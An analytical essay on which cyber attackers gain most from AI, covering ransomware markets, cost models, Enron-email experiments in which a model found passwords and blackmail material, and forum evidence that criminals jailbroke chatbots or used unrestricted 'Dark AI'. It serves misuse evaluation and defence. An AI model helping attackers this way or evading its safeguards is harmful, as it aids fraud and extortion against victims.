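# Which Cyber Attackers Gain Most from AI: Evidence from the Economics of Cybercrime

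## The attackers and the markets that connect them

Cybercrime is crime that targets or uses computers, such as breaking into networks, stealing data, extorting its owners and defrauding people online. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, criminals have had access to AI models that write fluent text and working code, and governments and AI companies have worried that such models will make attacks cheaper. Attackers are unlikely to benefit equally, because a teenager who cannot program, a gang with more stolen passwords than it has time to use and an intelligence agency with a thousand staff are short of different things. A tool that helps one of them may do little for another. AI developers and government institutes have limited time for misuse evaluations, which test whether, and how much, an AI model could help someone cause harm. Knowing which attackers gain most from AI would help them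 decide which kind to test for first.

### From lone hackers to a service industry

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people committed most of the serious computer crime. They met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and broke into company and government networks, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The World Wide Web then brought in many more people. Many of these newcomers, whom experienced hackers called "skids", ran other people's tools with little idea of how the tools worked.

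Those tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help with configuring and running them. Sellers found that they earned more by keeping the tools and charging for their use and the help together. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, in which specialists sell or rent parts of an attack, such as malware, hosting or access, to other criminals. Since the 2000s, separate groups have specialised in breaking into systems or in renting out networks of hijacked computers. Some of the work has become so routine that low-paid staff with almost no technical skill can do it.

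*IOCTA 2026* (2026), an assessment of online organised crime by the EU police agency Europol, describes a recent police case involving seven Latvians who ran a service renting out telephone numbers for opening fake accounts. They had at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers, who didn't need to know how to build such a service themselves, used it to create more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money.

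Cybercriminals are good at adapting what already exists but invent little. Hughes and colleagues argue that new classes of software flaw rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which has no research budget. University researchers, security companies and government agencies find them instead. Criminals put their ingenuity into business models and into repurposing legitimate products. Much of what limits a scheme's growth is dull work: administration, dealing with customers, and turning the proceeds into spendable money. An AI model that is very good at finding flaws would not necessarily make that work easier.

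### Who earns from a ransomware attack

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. It became a viable business in 2013, when the gang behind CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. Around 2018 criminals moved from attacking single computers to attacking the networks of large organisations, and many now also steal the data and threaten to publish it. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, splits such an attack into functions that different criminals can perform and sell to one another.

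Criminals usually harvest passwords in bulk or scan the internet for vulnerable machines before anyone has picked a victim. An initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the access to others, then sifts the results. The broker discards home computers, checks that the remaining accesses work, estimates the size of each network and looks up the company's finances to set a price. Aleksei Volkov of St Petersburg did this job for a ransomware group called Yanluowang in 2021 and 2022. A US court sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison*. Besides selling access, Volkov received a share of the ransom when a victim paid, according to the US Justice Department, as reported in ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*.

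The buyer is often a ransomware affiliate, who rents ransomware from an operator, carries out intrusions and shares the ransom with the operator. Affiliates take over the rest of the network, copy the data and set off the encryption. They keep most of the ransom because they do most of the hands-on work.

Ransomware operators write and maintain the malware, run a web portal where affiliates collect a fresh copy for each victim, and host the "leak site" where affiliates publish stolen files. An operator can have two decades of contacts in the trade. Maksim Silnikau, who created and ran the Ransom Cartel operation, had been active on Russian-language crime forums since at least 2005, according to ThaiCERT's *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison* (2026). But an operator may know little about the attacks made in its name. The NCSC notes that the LockBit group denied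 responsibility for the attack on Royal Mail, the British postal company, until it worked out which of its affiliates had done it.

The affiliate can then negotiate with the victim over a chat system that the operator supplies, or leave this to a specialist, since Europol lists negotiation among the services that some ransomware platforms include. In August 2025 a group called DragonForce also began offering affiliates an analysis of the stolen data, with call scripts and draft letters tailored to the victim. Finally, launderers split the cryptocurrency into small sums and pass it through several exchanges, some of them complicit, until it is hard to trace and ready to convert into ordinary money.

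Some groups keep nearly all of this in-house. The group behind Conti, once among the largest, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission. It disbanded for a time in 2022 after its leader apparently left with the wage money. Europol distinguishes closed groups of this general kind, whose members have often worked together for years, from semi-closed programmes that recruit selectively and public ones that let almost anyone sign up.

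All of these arrangements have a low yield. According to the NCSC, most accesses are opportunistic and few victims end up paying. A group's income therefore depends heavily on how many accesses it can work through and how well it chooses among them.

### Exploits, zero-days and n-days

Apart from stolen passwords, the main way into a network is a flaw in its software. An exploit is working code or a method that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. A flaw is called a zero-day if the vendor has no fix yet, because the vendor has had no days to repair it. An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on some systems.

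Criminals mostly exploit n-days. When a vendor releases an important patch, they compare it with the old software to see what it fixed, and in most cases an exploit is widely available on criminal forums within a week, according to the NCSC. Many organisations take far longer to update. Zero-days are expensive to develop, and an ordinary gang has little reason to pay for one when so many machines are unpatched. The best-known exception is Cl0p, a closed group that has repeatedly used zero-days to steal from many organisations at once.

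### Three attacker populations

An attacker population is a group of attackers with similar skill, resources and aims. Three populations are enough for most purposes. Low-skill, high-volume actors run scams, phishing and untargeted break-ins, mostly with tools that others made. Mid-tier criminal groups include the brokers, affiliates and operators described above, who make a living from intrusions. States act through intelligence agencies, armed forces and the hacking groups that work for them, usually for espionage or sabotage. The populations differ in their cost curves, which show how much money and working time an attacker needs to carry out a given number of attacks.

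Security researchers often use a finer scale. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, devised it in 2024 to describe who might steal an AI company's models. It has five operational capacity levels, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), and each level includes the capacities of those below it. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Its last column roughly matches the levels to the three populations.

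| Level | An operation comparable to | Budget for the operation | Closest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, working for several days with no existing infrastructure | Up to $1,000 | Low-skill and high-volume actors |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, working for several weeks with personal infrastructure | Up to $10,000 | Abler low-skill actors; smaller mid-tier criminals |
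| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months with major infrastructure | Up to $1 million | Mid-tier criminal groups |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, working for a year with state resources | Up to $10 million | States, in their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in a handful of operations |

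The fit is loose, since OC3 also includes disgruntled employees and well-resourced terrorist organisations, neither of which belongs to any of the three populations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar match in its models of nine kinds of attack. It places phishing at OC1, access brokers at OC2, ransomware at OC3, sabotage of infrastructure at OC4 and espionage at OC5.

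The levels classify operations, however, and the same people can work at several of them. An experienced hacker who launches a completely untargeted attack is running an OC1 operation. A capable gang that spends little effort on a minor victim is running an OC2 operation. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Murray and colleagues use "OC3 actor" as shorthand for someone whose highest-level operations are OC3, though that person may also run lower-level ones.

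Renting further weakens the link between attackers' skill and the tools they use. Europol reports that Phobos, a ransomware service that police disrupted, let customers with minimal technical expertise run their own campaigns. Someone with the skill and budget of OC1 could therefore use tools that a mid-tier group had built. But renting a tool does not give an attacker everything else that such a group has. The NCSC assesses that the smaller, less skilled groups that buy ransomware code outright are less likely to extract large ransoms from big companies, and often lack the connections to join more profitable arrangements. States also buy from these markets, where Europol describes state-linked attackers as "customers among other customers", so a government may be behind an attack that uses criminal tools.

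### What counts as a gain

The baseline for measuring AI's effect includes everything already on sale in these markets. Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results with AI over what the same attacker achieves with existing tools alone. If a novice can already download a working script, a model that writes an equivalent one provides no uplift. Researchers can measure uplift directly in a human uplift study, a trial that compares people doing a task with and without AI access. Murray and colleagues separate three forms of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to target bigger or better-defended victims.

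Uplift on one task does not necessarily improve the whole attack. Each attacker has a bottleneck, the step that limits how many attacks succeed or make money, and making the other steps easier changes little. If accesses become easier to get, an affiliate with a backlog of unused ones will not earn much more.

Even when AI improves the result, "gain" can mean three things: each attacker makes more profit or succeeds more often, more people become attackers because entry is easier, or victims suffer more harm, regardless of who profits. One can increase without the others, because newcomers can cause saturation, in which the return per attack falls as more attackers compete for the same victims, platforms or infrastructure.

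Ransomware in 2025 shows that attackers' income is a poor guide to the damage they cause. Attacks rose by 50% while ransom payments fell by 8%, according to figures from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average attack brought in almost two-fifths less than a year earlier, while many more organisations had to deal with one. The rise in attacks may be overstated, because such counts often rely on leak sites, which don't list victims who pay. If more victims refuse to pay, the count can rise even when the number of attacks does not. The figures also don't isolate any effect of AI. Anyone comparing how much different populations of attackers gain should say whether they mean income or damage.

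### Three rival answers

One view is that AI helps novices most because it supplies the skill they lack. Williams argues in *Acting in Self-Defense*, a 2025 opinion article, that cheap language models are removing the technical obstacles to serious crime. In an early forecast, British officials similarly warned that AI was already making it easier to get into cybercrime, according to Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*.

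Hughes and colleagues studied discussions on underground forums and came close to the opposite view. They found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled and gave beginners little that ready-made scripts did not. A plausible reason is that users have to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong.

The remaining answer is that AI helps whoever is short of labour, at any level of skill. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl take a version of this position on ransomware. They argue that gangs have never lacked access to victims, and that AI may make its first real difference in sorting the masses of stolen data that gangs do not have the people to read.

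## How AI changes the cost of an attack

Whether AI helps novices, experts or understaffed attackers most depends on what an attack costs and which cost limits how much the attacker can do. Security economists studied these costs before criminals had language models, and more recent papers have added AI to the analysis.

### What an attack is worth

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a short formula for criminals who want money:

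*value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit*

"Profit per exploit" means what the attacker makes from each victim, after paying to turn access into money. An attacker can increase total profit by making more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less to gain access. For example, an exploit that costs $10,000 to develop and makes $2 per victim is profitable only if it reaches more than 5,000 victims.

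The cost of developing an exploit depends only weakly on how many people use the software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and mostly left obscure programs alone, even though these have weaker protection.

Attacks have stayed generic for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers had to choose between depth, putting a lot of effort into one valuable target, and breadth, using the same low-effort attack on millions of people. A phishing email researched and written for one finance director is an example of depth. Standard phishing emails and ransomware against home computers rely on breadth. Nearly everyone wants their files back, so criminals can use the same ransom demand on every machine. Many victims have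 something on their computer that they would pay more to protect, but searching a million machines for it would have been too much work.

Language models reduce the need for this choice because they can read and respond to whatever they find on each machine without using a person's time. Their mistakes matter less to attackers than to most businesses. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. An agent that usually fails can still make money if each attempt is cheap enough. Both papers assume a technically capable criminal group that is short of labour, so neither shows that AI can turn a beginner into a capable attacker.

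### What it cost to search the Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on a public collection of half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. They first searched for passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers. An older tool, of the kind companies use to prevent data leaks, processed all the emails for $1.50. It found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its hits were correct, but even the most cost-efficient models cost $60 to $100 to run on the collection.

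The language model found about twice as many passwords for at least 40 times the price. Carlini and colleagues calculated that it was more profitable only if a password was worth more than $0.40 to the thief, assuming that removing false hits cost nothing. They also warn against reading much into the raw counts, because people email passwords far less often now than when Enron's staff wrote these messages.

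Their second test was a task the older tool could not do at all. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. From hints spread over many messages, Claude correctly concluded that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Running Claude on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

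Carlini and colleagues spent $270 running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 200 browser extensions, small add-on programs that each had fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, not counting the cost of checking. They thought this was still too expensive for criminals. Companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for a report of a similar flaw, so one that affects a few hundred people can't be worth much.

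These figures date from early 2025, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply since. It was already falling then. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 had cost at launch, and it identified passwords more accurately. A further tenfold fall would bring the blackmail search down to a few hundred dollars, or a few dollars per employee, and a password would need to be worth only about four cents. AI models have also become more capable. Carlini and colleagues wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but by 2026 models had been publicly shown doing so in mature projects, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). The paper argues for judging such work by validated results rather than the number of candidate flaws.

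### Why most possible attacks never happen

Zhuo and colleagues describe agents that probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research had already answered a similar claim about automated scripts, arguing that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone continuously and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) criticises the traditional picture of a determined attacker who tries everything against a single defender. There are far too few attackers for each of the two billion internet users to face one like this. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. A criminal who wants money needs the average gain from an attack, counting failures, to exceed its cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

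*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of an attacker who uses the name of someone's dog to get into their bank account. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so an attack that looks easy against one person would lose money on a large scale.

Herley separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a computer virus, doubling that number adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, someone has to work on each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost. Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* that with a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible". Some frauds combine the two types, such as the "Nigerian prince"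 scam, which begins with a mass email but then requires a person to talk each respondent into paying.

An attacker who works on victims one at a time has to choose them well. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, so an attacker looking for wealthy victims should ignore nearly everybody. The attacker also has to recognise good targets from the outside. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attack in 20 must succeed for the attacker to profit, then the attacker needs an observable clue that is 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. Herley compares this with breast cancer screening, where a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among those without it.

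AI could greatly lower the success rate an attacker needs. The attacker needed one success in 20 because each attempt was expensive. If AI cut the full cost per target to a tenth, one success in 200 would be enough, and the clue would need to be only 50 times more common among good targets than among others. If the cost fell to a hundredth, the clue would need to be only five times more common, and a screening method no better than a mammogram would be accurate enough. Attackers could then work on each victim in depth and still attack many. But the whole cost per target would have to fall, including the cost of getting paid.

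Getting paid is often the hard part of an attack. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so password thieves rely on money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way the bank can't undo. A mule is useful for only one or two transfers. Herley therefore concludes that the difficulty of recruiting mules, not of stealing passwords, limits this business. In a simulated attack that used about $3 worth of AI, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fill in a $500 transfer on a bank's website. The real site would have asked the customer for a second confirmation. Even if the transfer had gone through, a thief would have needed a mule.

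Ransomware gangs largely avoid this problem because their victims pay them in cryptocurrency, but they can't take more than a victim has. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted agreed strongly that ransoms depend more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. Some thought AI could raise payments by finding more damaging documents or by better estimating what a victim can afford. Most estimates of the increase were modest, even for very capable models. The formula's "profit per exploit" may therefore have less room to grow than the Enron blackmail test suggests.

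### From a new scheme to a crowded market

These costs matter at different stages of a criminal business. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divides the development of their businesses into six stages: the preconditions that make the business possible, the barriers to entry, the pathways to growth, the bottlenecks that slow growth, the reasons defenders fail to stop it, and the saturation that limits its size.

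Ransomware fits this sequence fairly well. Strong encryption and cryptocurrency were its preconditions, and renting out the malware lowered the barrier to entry and opened a pathway to growth. The affiliates' backlog of unused access to networks is a bottleneck, and slow patching is one reason defenders fail. Saturation would mean that gangs were competing for the same victims, or that the volume of attacks had led organisations to keep better backups and refuse to pay.

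Unlike ordinary entrepreneurs, criminals have no investors, so they have to pay for new products out of their own profits. A summary of *Silicon den* on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, compares them to people running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Relying on their own profits could make AI attractive to them, since a gang can buy a small amount of AI use and stop if it doesn't pay, whereas a new employee needs wages and might talk to the police. It also makes them unlikely to spend thousands of dollars on an experiment like the Enron one without a good idea of what they would earn.

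Depending on the stage of an attack, AI may lower a barrier to entry, which lets more people become attackers, or relieve a bottleneck, which lets existing groups grow. Neither increases the number of victims who are able and willing to pay, so both bring the market closer to saturation.

### The bottleneck formula

When working time is what limits an attacker, the effect of speeding up part of the work is easy to calculate. Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each attack, and AI makes 40 hours of that work ten times faster. That part now takes four hours, which brings the total with the other 60 hours to 64. The gang can therefore carry out about 1.6 times as many attacks as before.

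In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *k*, the time per attack falls from 1 to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*. The number of attacks that the same people can carry out therefore rises by

*1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)*

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run when they speed up part of it. With *k* = 10, output rises to about 1.6 times its original level if *f* = 0.4 and about 5.3 times if *f* = 0.9. Even if AI did its part instantly, output could not exceed 1/(1 − *f*) times its original level, because people would still have to do the rest.

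The table applies the formula to one attacker from each population. The values of *f* are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| Attacker | Work that AI speeds up | Work that remains | Illustrative *f* | Output if *k* = 10 | Output if AI's part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer running a scam | Writing messages, answering replies | Collecting the money, replacing blocked accounts | 0.9 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
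| Ransomware affiliate | Exploring networks, sorting stolen files | Choosing victims, negotiating, laundering | 0.6 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| State team | Coding, translating, reading | Planning, approvals, testing, avoiding discovery | 0.4 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

The spammer's share is high because the software that sends the messages already needs almost no human time, so most of the job is conversations. The share could easily be lower if the spammer also has to do the tedious maintenance that *Crime is boring* describes. With a share of 0.5, the spammer's output would rise by a factor of only 1.8. AI agents might be able to take over some of the maintenance, but Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of this in forum posts up to December 2025.

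The share of the work that AI can do usually matters more than how fast AI does it. For the affiliate, doubling the speedup *k* from 10 to 20 raises the gain from 2.2 to 2.3 times, while increasing the share *f* from 0.6 to 0.7 raises it to 2.7. More capable AI models can increase the share. In the browser extension test, the researchers had to check all 54 reports themselves, so AI did not speed up that part of the work. If a model could check the reports reliably, the checking would count toward *f*.

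The multipliers measure the number of attacks, and some attacks do more harm than others. A leading cyber power that can mount 100 standard state operations (level OC4) a year could mount about 156 if the state team's figures applied to all of them. Those 56 extra operations could easily do more damage than a fivefold increase in one spammer's messages.

The formula also fails when something other than working time is scarce. A password thief who can recruit only ten mules a month will not earn five times as much by stealing five times as many passwords.

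### Free scripts and crowded markets

The value of *k* depends on what the attacker would use without AI. If a free script already does a job in a minute, AI can save almost no time, however long the job would take by hand. AI therefore has to improve on the cheapest substitute, which may be a rented service or a free script. Hughes and colleagues note that developers often give away scripts that have become less effective.

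The Enron tests show that AI's value to an attacker depends heavily on what else could do the job. In the password search, the alternative was a tool that cost $1.50, and AI was not clearly worth the extra money. Herley's evidence weakens the case for AI further, since he reports that stolen bank credentials sell for a tiny fraction of what is in the account and that most other passwords are worthless. In the blackmail search, the only real substitute was a person, who would need almost 1,400 hours to spend ten seconds on each of half a million emails. Using AI for the same job cost several thousand dollars, or a few dollars for each of those hours, so it was already competitive with cheap labour in early 2025. The gains are likely to be largest for attackers who have a lot of work that varies from victim to victim and that no existing tool can do.

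Even a real saving can disappear once every attacker has it. Suppose every spammer sends 5.3 times as many messages to the same people, and those who fall for them have no more money than before. Each message then earns less than a fifth of what it used to, and spammers as a group are no richer, though everyone else gets more spam. An individual spammer may still have to adopt AI to avoid losing income to the others. Scalable attacks are especially prone to this because, as Herley points out, anything that reaches millions of people also attracts competitors and defenders. Total takings can be small even for a large operation, and the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

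Hughes and colleagues found something similar among people who fill websites with low-quality text to earn money from advertising. Their income was already falling, partly because Google had begun to answer searches with its own AI summaries. They responded by using language models to write more pages, hoping to make up for earning less from each one. Many still had to edit the text heavily to keep Google from downgrading their sites.

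Saturation probably affects the three populations to different degrees. Ransomware affiliates compete for victims, but each attack takes enough work that they are further from exhausting the supply. Spies have less reason to worry about competitors, since two governments can read the same ministry's emails without either getting less from them. But spies can still collect more than they have analysts to read.

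### Attackers who do not want money

Carlini and colleagues' formula applies only to attackers who want to make a profit, but they also mention others who act out of curiosity or ideology, who want to disrupt a service or steal trade secrets, or who work for a government. These attackers also have limited time and money, so the bottleneck formula can apply to them. But they don't need many victims to cover their costs, and one target may be worth almost any effort to them.

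Attackers without a financial motive also skip what is often the hardest step, turning access into money. Herley notes that in many of their attacks, the attacker has succeeded as soon as he gets in. In his example, attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Matt Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Herley argues that they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from this access, even though it let them do Honan serious harm. An attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't need money mules or a victim with money in the bank, so AI that makes break-ins cheaper could lead more directly to harm.

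It is harder to say how much states gain from AI. Carlini and colleagues left them out, reasoning that governments already have all the resources they need for sophisticated attacks and that the AI models of early 2025 were unlikely to add much. This is plausible for a single operation against a target that a government badly wants, because it can assign more people, but less convincing for everything else a government might want to do. The leading cyber powers reserve their most elaborate operations for a few targets, which suggests that they too are limited by some resource, likely skilled staff.

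## Novices: whether AI replaces missing skill

Beginners have used other people's hacking tools since the 1990s, so a lack of skill has never kept them out of cybercrime entirely. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a growing gap between skill and ability. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Their claim was partly bravado, but doing serious damage then required skill. Schneier argues that AI models can now carry out attacks for people who give them minimal instructions, though skilled users still get better results.

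If he is right, far more people could become capable attackers. But AI would have to give them more than the scripts and rented services they can already get. Evidence from before 2026 suggests that it mostly didn't give them more, but evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents now do, at least against weak defences.

### What forum users wrote about AI up to 2025

Hughes and colleagues studied underground forums using CrimeBB, a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts. They searched it for words related to AI and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Some accounts, such as the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, mistakenly give the size of the whole database as the amount of material analysed.

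Two of them then read 3,203 threads closely. They had drawn 600 of these at random, and a language model had picked the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding. The model's picks alone would have been misleading, because they were full of long discussions about coding with AI, which were rare on the forums as a whole, and missed more common uses that appeared in the random samples. Collecting only striking examples of AI-assisted hacking is likely to mislead in the same way.

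Much of the early excitement was about "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as having no safeguards and often as specially trained for crime. Many forum users asked for free access to them, but few described doing anything useful with them. Some complained that the chatbots could not produce working code without a lot of expert guidance. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Removing the refusals usually did not help customers much, because they did not know what to ask for or how to use the answer. Discussion of Dark AI has declined since early 2024.

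Ordinary chatbots were more popular, mainly with people who could already program. One user had spent an hour trying ten scripts for handling email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. But many success stories came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies. Users warned that someone who doesn't understand code can't tell which part has broken, or even explain the problem to the chatbot. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. Beginners who wanted to commit crimes still mostly used ready-made scripts.

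Safeguards also made AI less useful. Early on, forum users found it fairly easy to get forbidden answers from the main chatbots. By late 2024 they were complaining that the methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to models they could run on their own computers, but these were slower and much less capable. The researchers concluded that safeguards had added enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse by beginners, even though a determined person could get past them. A scheme that earns a few dollars per victim may not be worth running if it takes several extra hours of work every week. Schneier expects this protection to fade, because models that people can run themselves keep improving and nobody can enforce safeguards on them.

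Learning to hack is also a social activity. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers wanted company and recognition as well as information, and many were annoyed when other members posted chatbot-written text. Criminals also need contacts to find partners, buy services and launder money. A chatbot can explain how these arrangements work, but newcomers still need other people to vouch for them.

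### Search spam and romance fraud

AI was more useful in schemes that had always depended on producing a lot of cheap material. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then steadily declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest this was because people had got the method to work. Others used chatbots to write e-books, often hoping to earn a few hundred dollars a week. A newer idea was to get chatbots to recommend a particular company. Spammers are well placed to try this because they already run fake accounts on sites such as Reddit, which some AI services use as a source.

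Romance fraudsters and people who sell sexual chats under a false identity used AI in three ways. Some tried to talk to more victims at once, and others tried to be more convincing to a few. Some also used it for background work, such as getting past identity checks when setting up fake accounts. One seller replied to every contact with voice messages in a cloned voice and made fake video calls only for the rare customers who demanded proof.

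Forum users thought AI was also making the business harder. Customers had become more suspicious of automated messages, and some people who might once have fallen for a scam were now talking to AI companions instead. One member advised a seller who was working with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. AI had also made pictures cheap for everyone to produce, so having them no longer gave anyone an advantage. Another member guessed that if 5,000 members copied a popular scheme based on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail, because attracting followers takes money and advertising.

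Fraudsters therefore used AI to produce more text, images or conversation, and seldom to make up for a lack of hacking skill. They still needed time and experience, though not in hacking, to avoid the platforms' spam filters.

### Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways AI could change cybercrime. They call the milder one Vibercrime, after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Skilled programmers would become somewhat more productive, and more beginners would enter the business, many of them selling unreliable tools they didn't understand. But criminals would still buy and sell the same services and make money in the same ways.

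The more extreme scenario is the Stand-Alone Complex, a name taken from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. AI agents would do so much of the work that one person could buy a "crime gang in a box" instead of hiring specialists. People would still have some work to do, because the agents would break down and defenders would respond. Criminals would also compete harder for hijacked computers, servers and customers.

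In the Vibercrime scenario, AI lowers the barrier to entry but leaves newcomers with most of the later work. In the Stand-Alone Complex scenario, AI speeds up nearly the whole attack, so the share *f* in the bottleneck formula approaches one, and an individual's operation could grow very quickly until victims or infrastructure ran short. The researchers concluded that, up to the end of 2025, even talk of Vibercrime may have overstated how much had changed.

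The researchers studied forums that anyone can join, so their sample leaves out invitation-only groups and people who work alone. A criminal who has found a profitable use for AI also has good reason not to advertise it. The researchers reply that useful methods normally lead to guides, tools and services for sale, and that people did discuss AI openly where it was working, as in search spam. This is a reasonable argument against a large, widespread change, but it doesn't rule out a small number of successful users.

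A market of this kind may have started to form in 2026. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, reports a rise since 1 January in forum posts offering to hire or partner with people who can use AI for crime. Other users were selling access to commercial models. Sophos had not checked many of the posters' claims, and some forum members were still asking for help with basic set-up. The job advertisements also suggest that many criminals lack the skill to use AI well, and if they have to hire someone for it, AI becomes another part of cybercrime-as-a-service.

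AI could also increase the number of skilled attackers without teaching novices anything. Many forum users feared losing legitimate programming jobs to AI, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push trained developers into cybercrime.

### A trial with 157 participants

Forum posts can't show how the same kind of person would have done without AI. To test this, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a human uplift study from RAND. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). About half of the 157 participants had access to AI, and the rest did not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

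Participants worked on three "attack chains", each a series of linked challenges covering an operation from start to finish. They had up to eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains in completion were generally not statistically significant.

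AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. In economic terms, it lowered a barrier to entry. People who would have given up in the first hour carried on, though most still got stuck later.

Novices who completed a challenge with AI did so 2.2 times faster than those who completed it without AI, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster. If AI did its part of the work ten times faster than a person, the bottleneck formula implies that it sped up about 60% of the novices' work and 30% of the technical participants' work. These speed gains were not statistically significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and those who needed AI to finish may have been slower to begin with, so the true gain could be larger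 than measured.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further attempts. The trial therefore measured how much models with working safeguards helped, and a criminal using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

### Why an insignificant result is not a zero

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A small trial can easily miss this threshold even when the effect is real and important.

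Suppose, for illustration, that the trial had 39 novices with AI and 39 without, and that 17 of the first group and 10 of the second finished the easiest chain. The gain would be 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of about −3 to +39 points. The interval includes zero, so the result would not be statistically significant. But it also includes a gain of 26 points, which would double the completion rate and would fit the data better than no effect.

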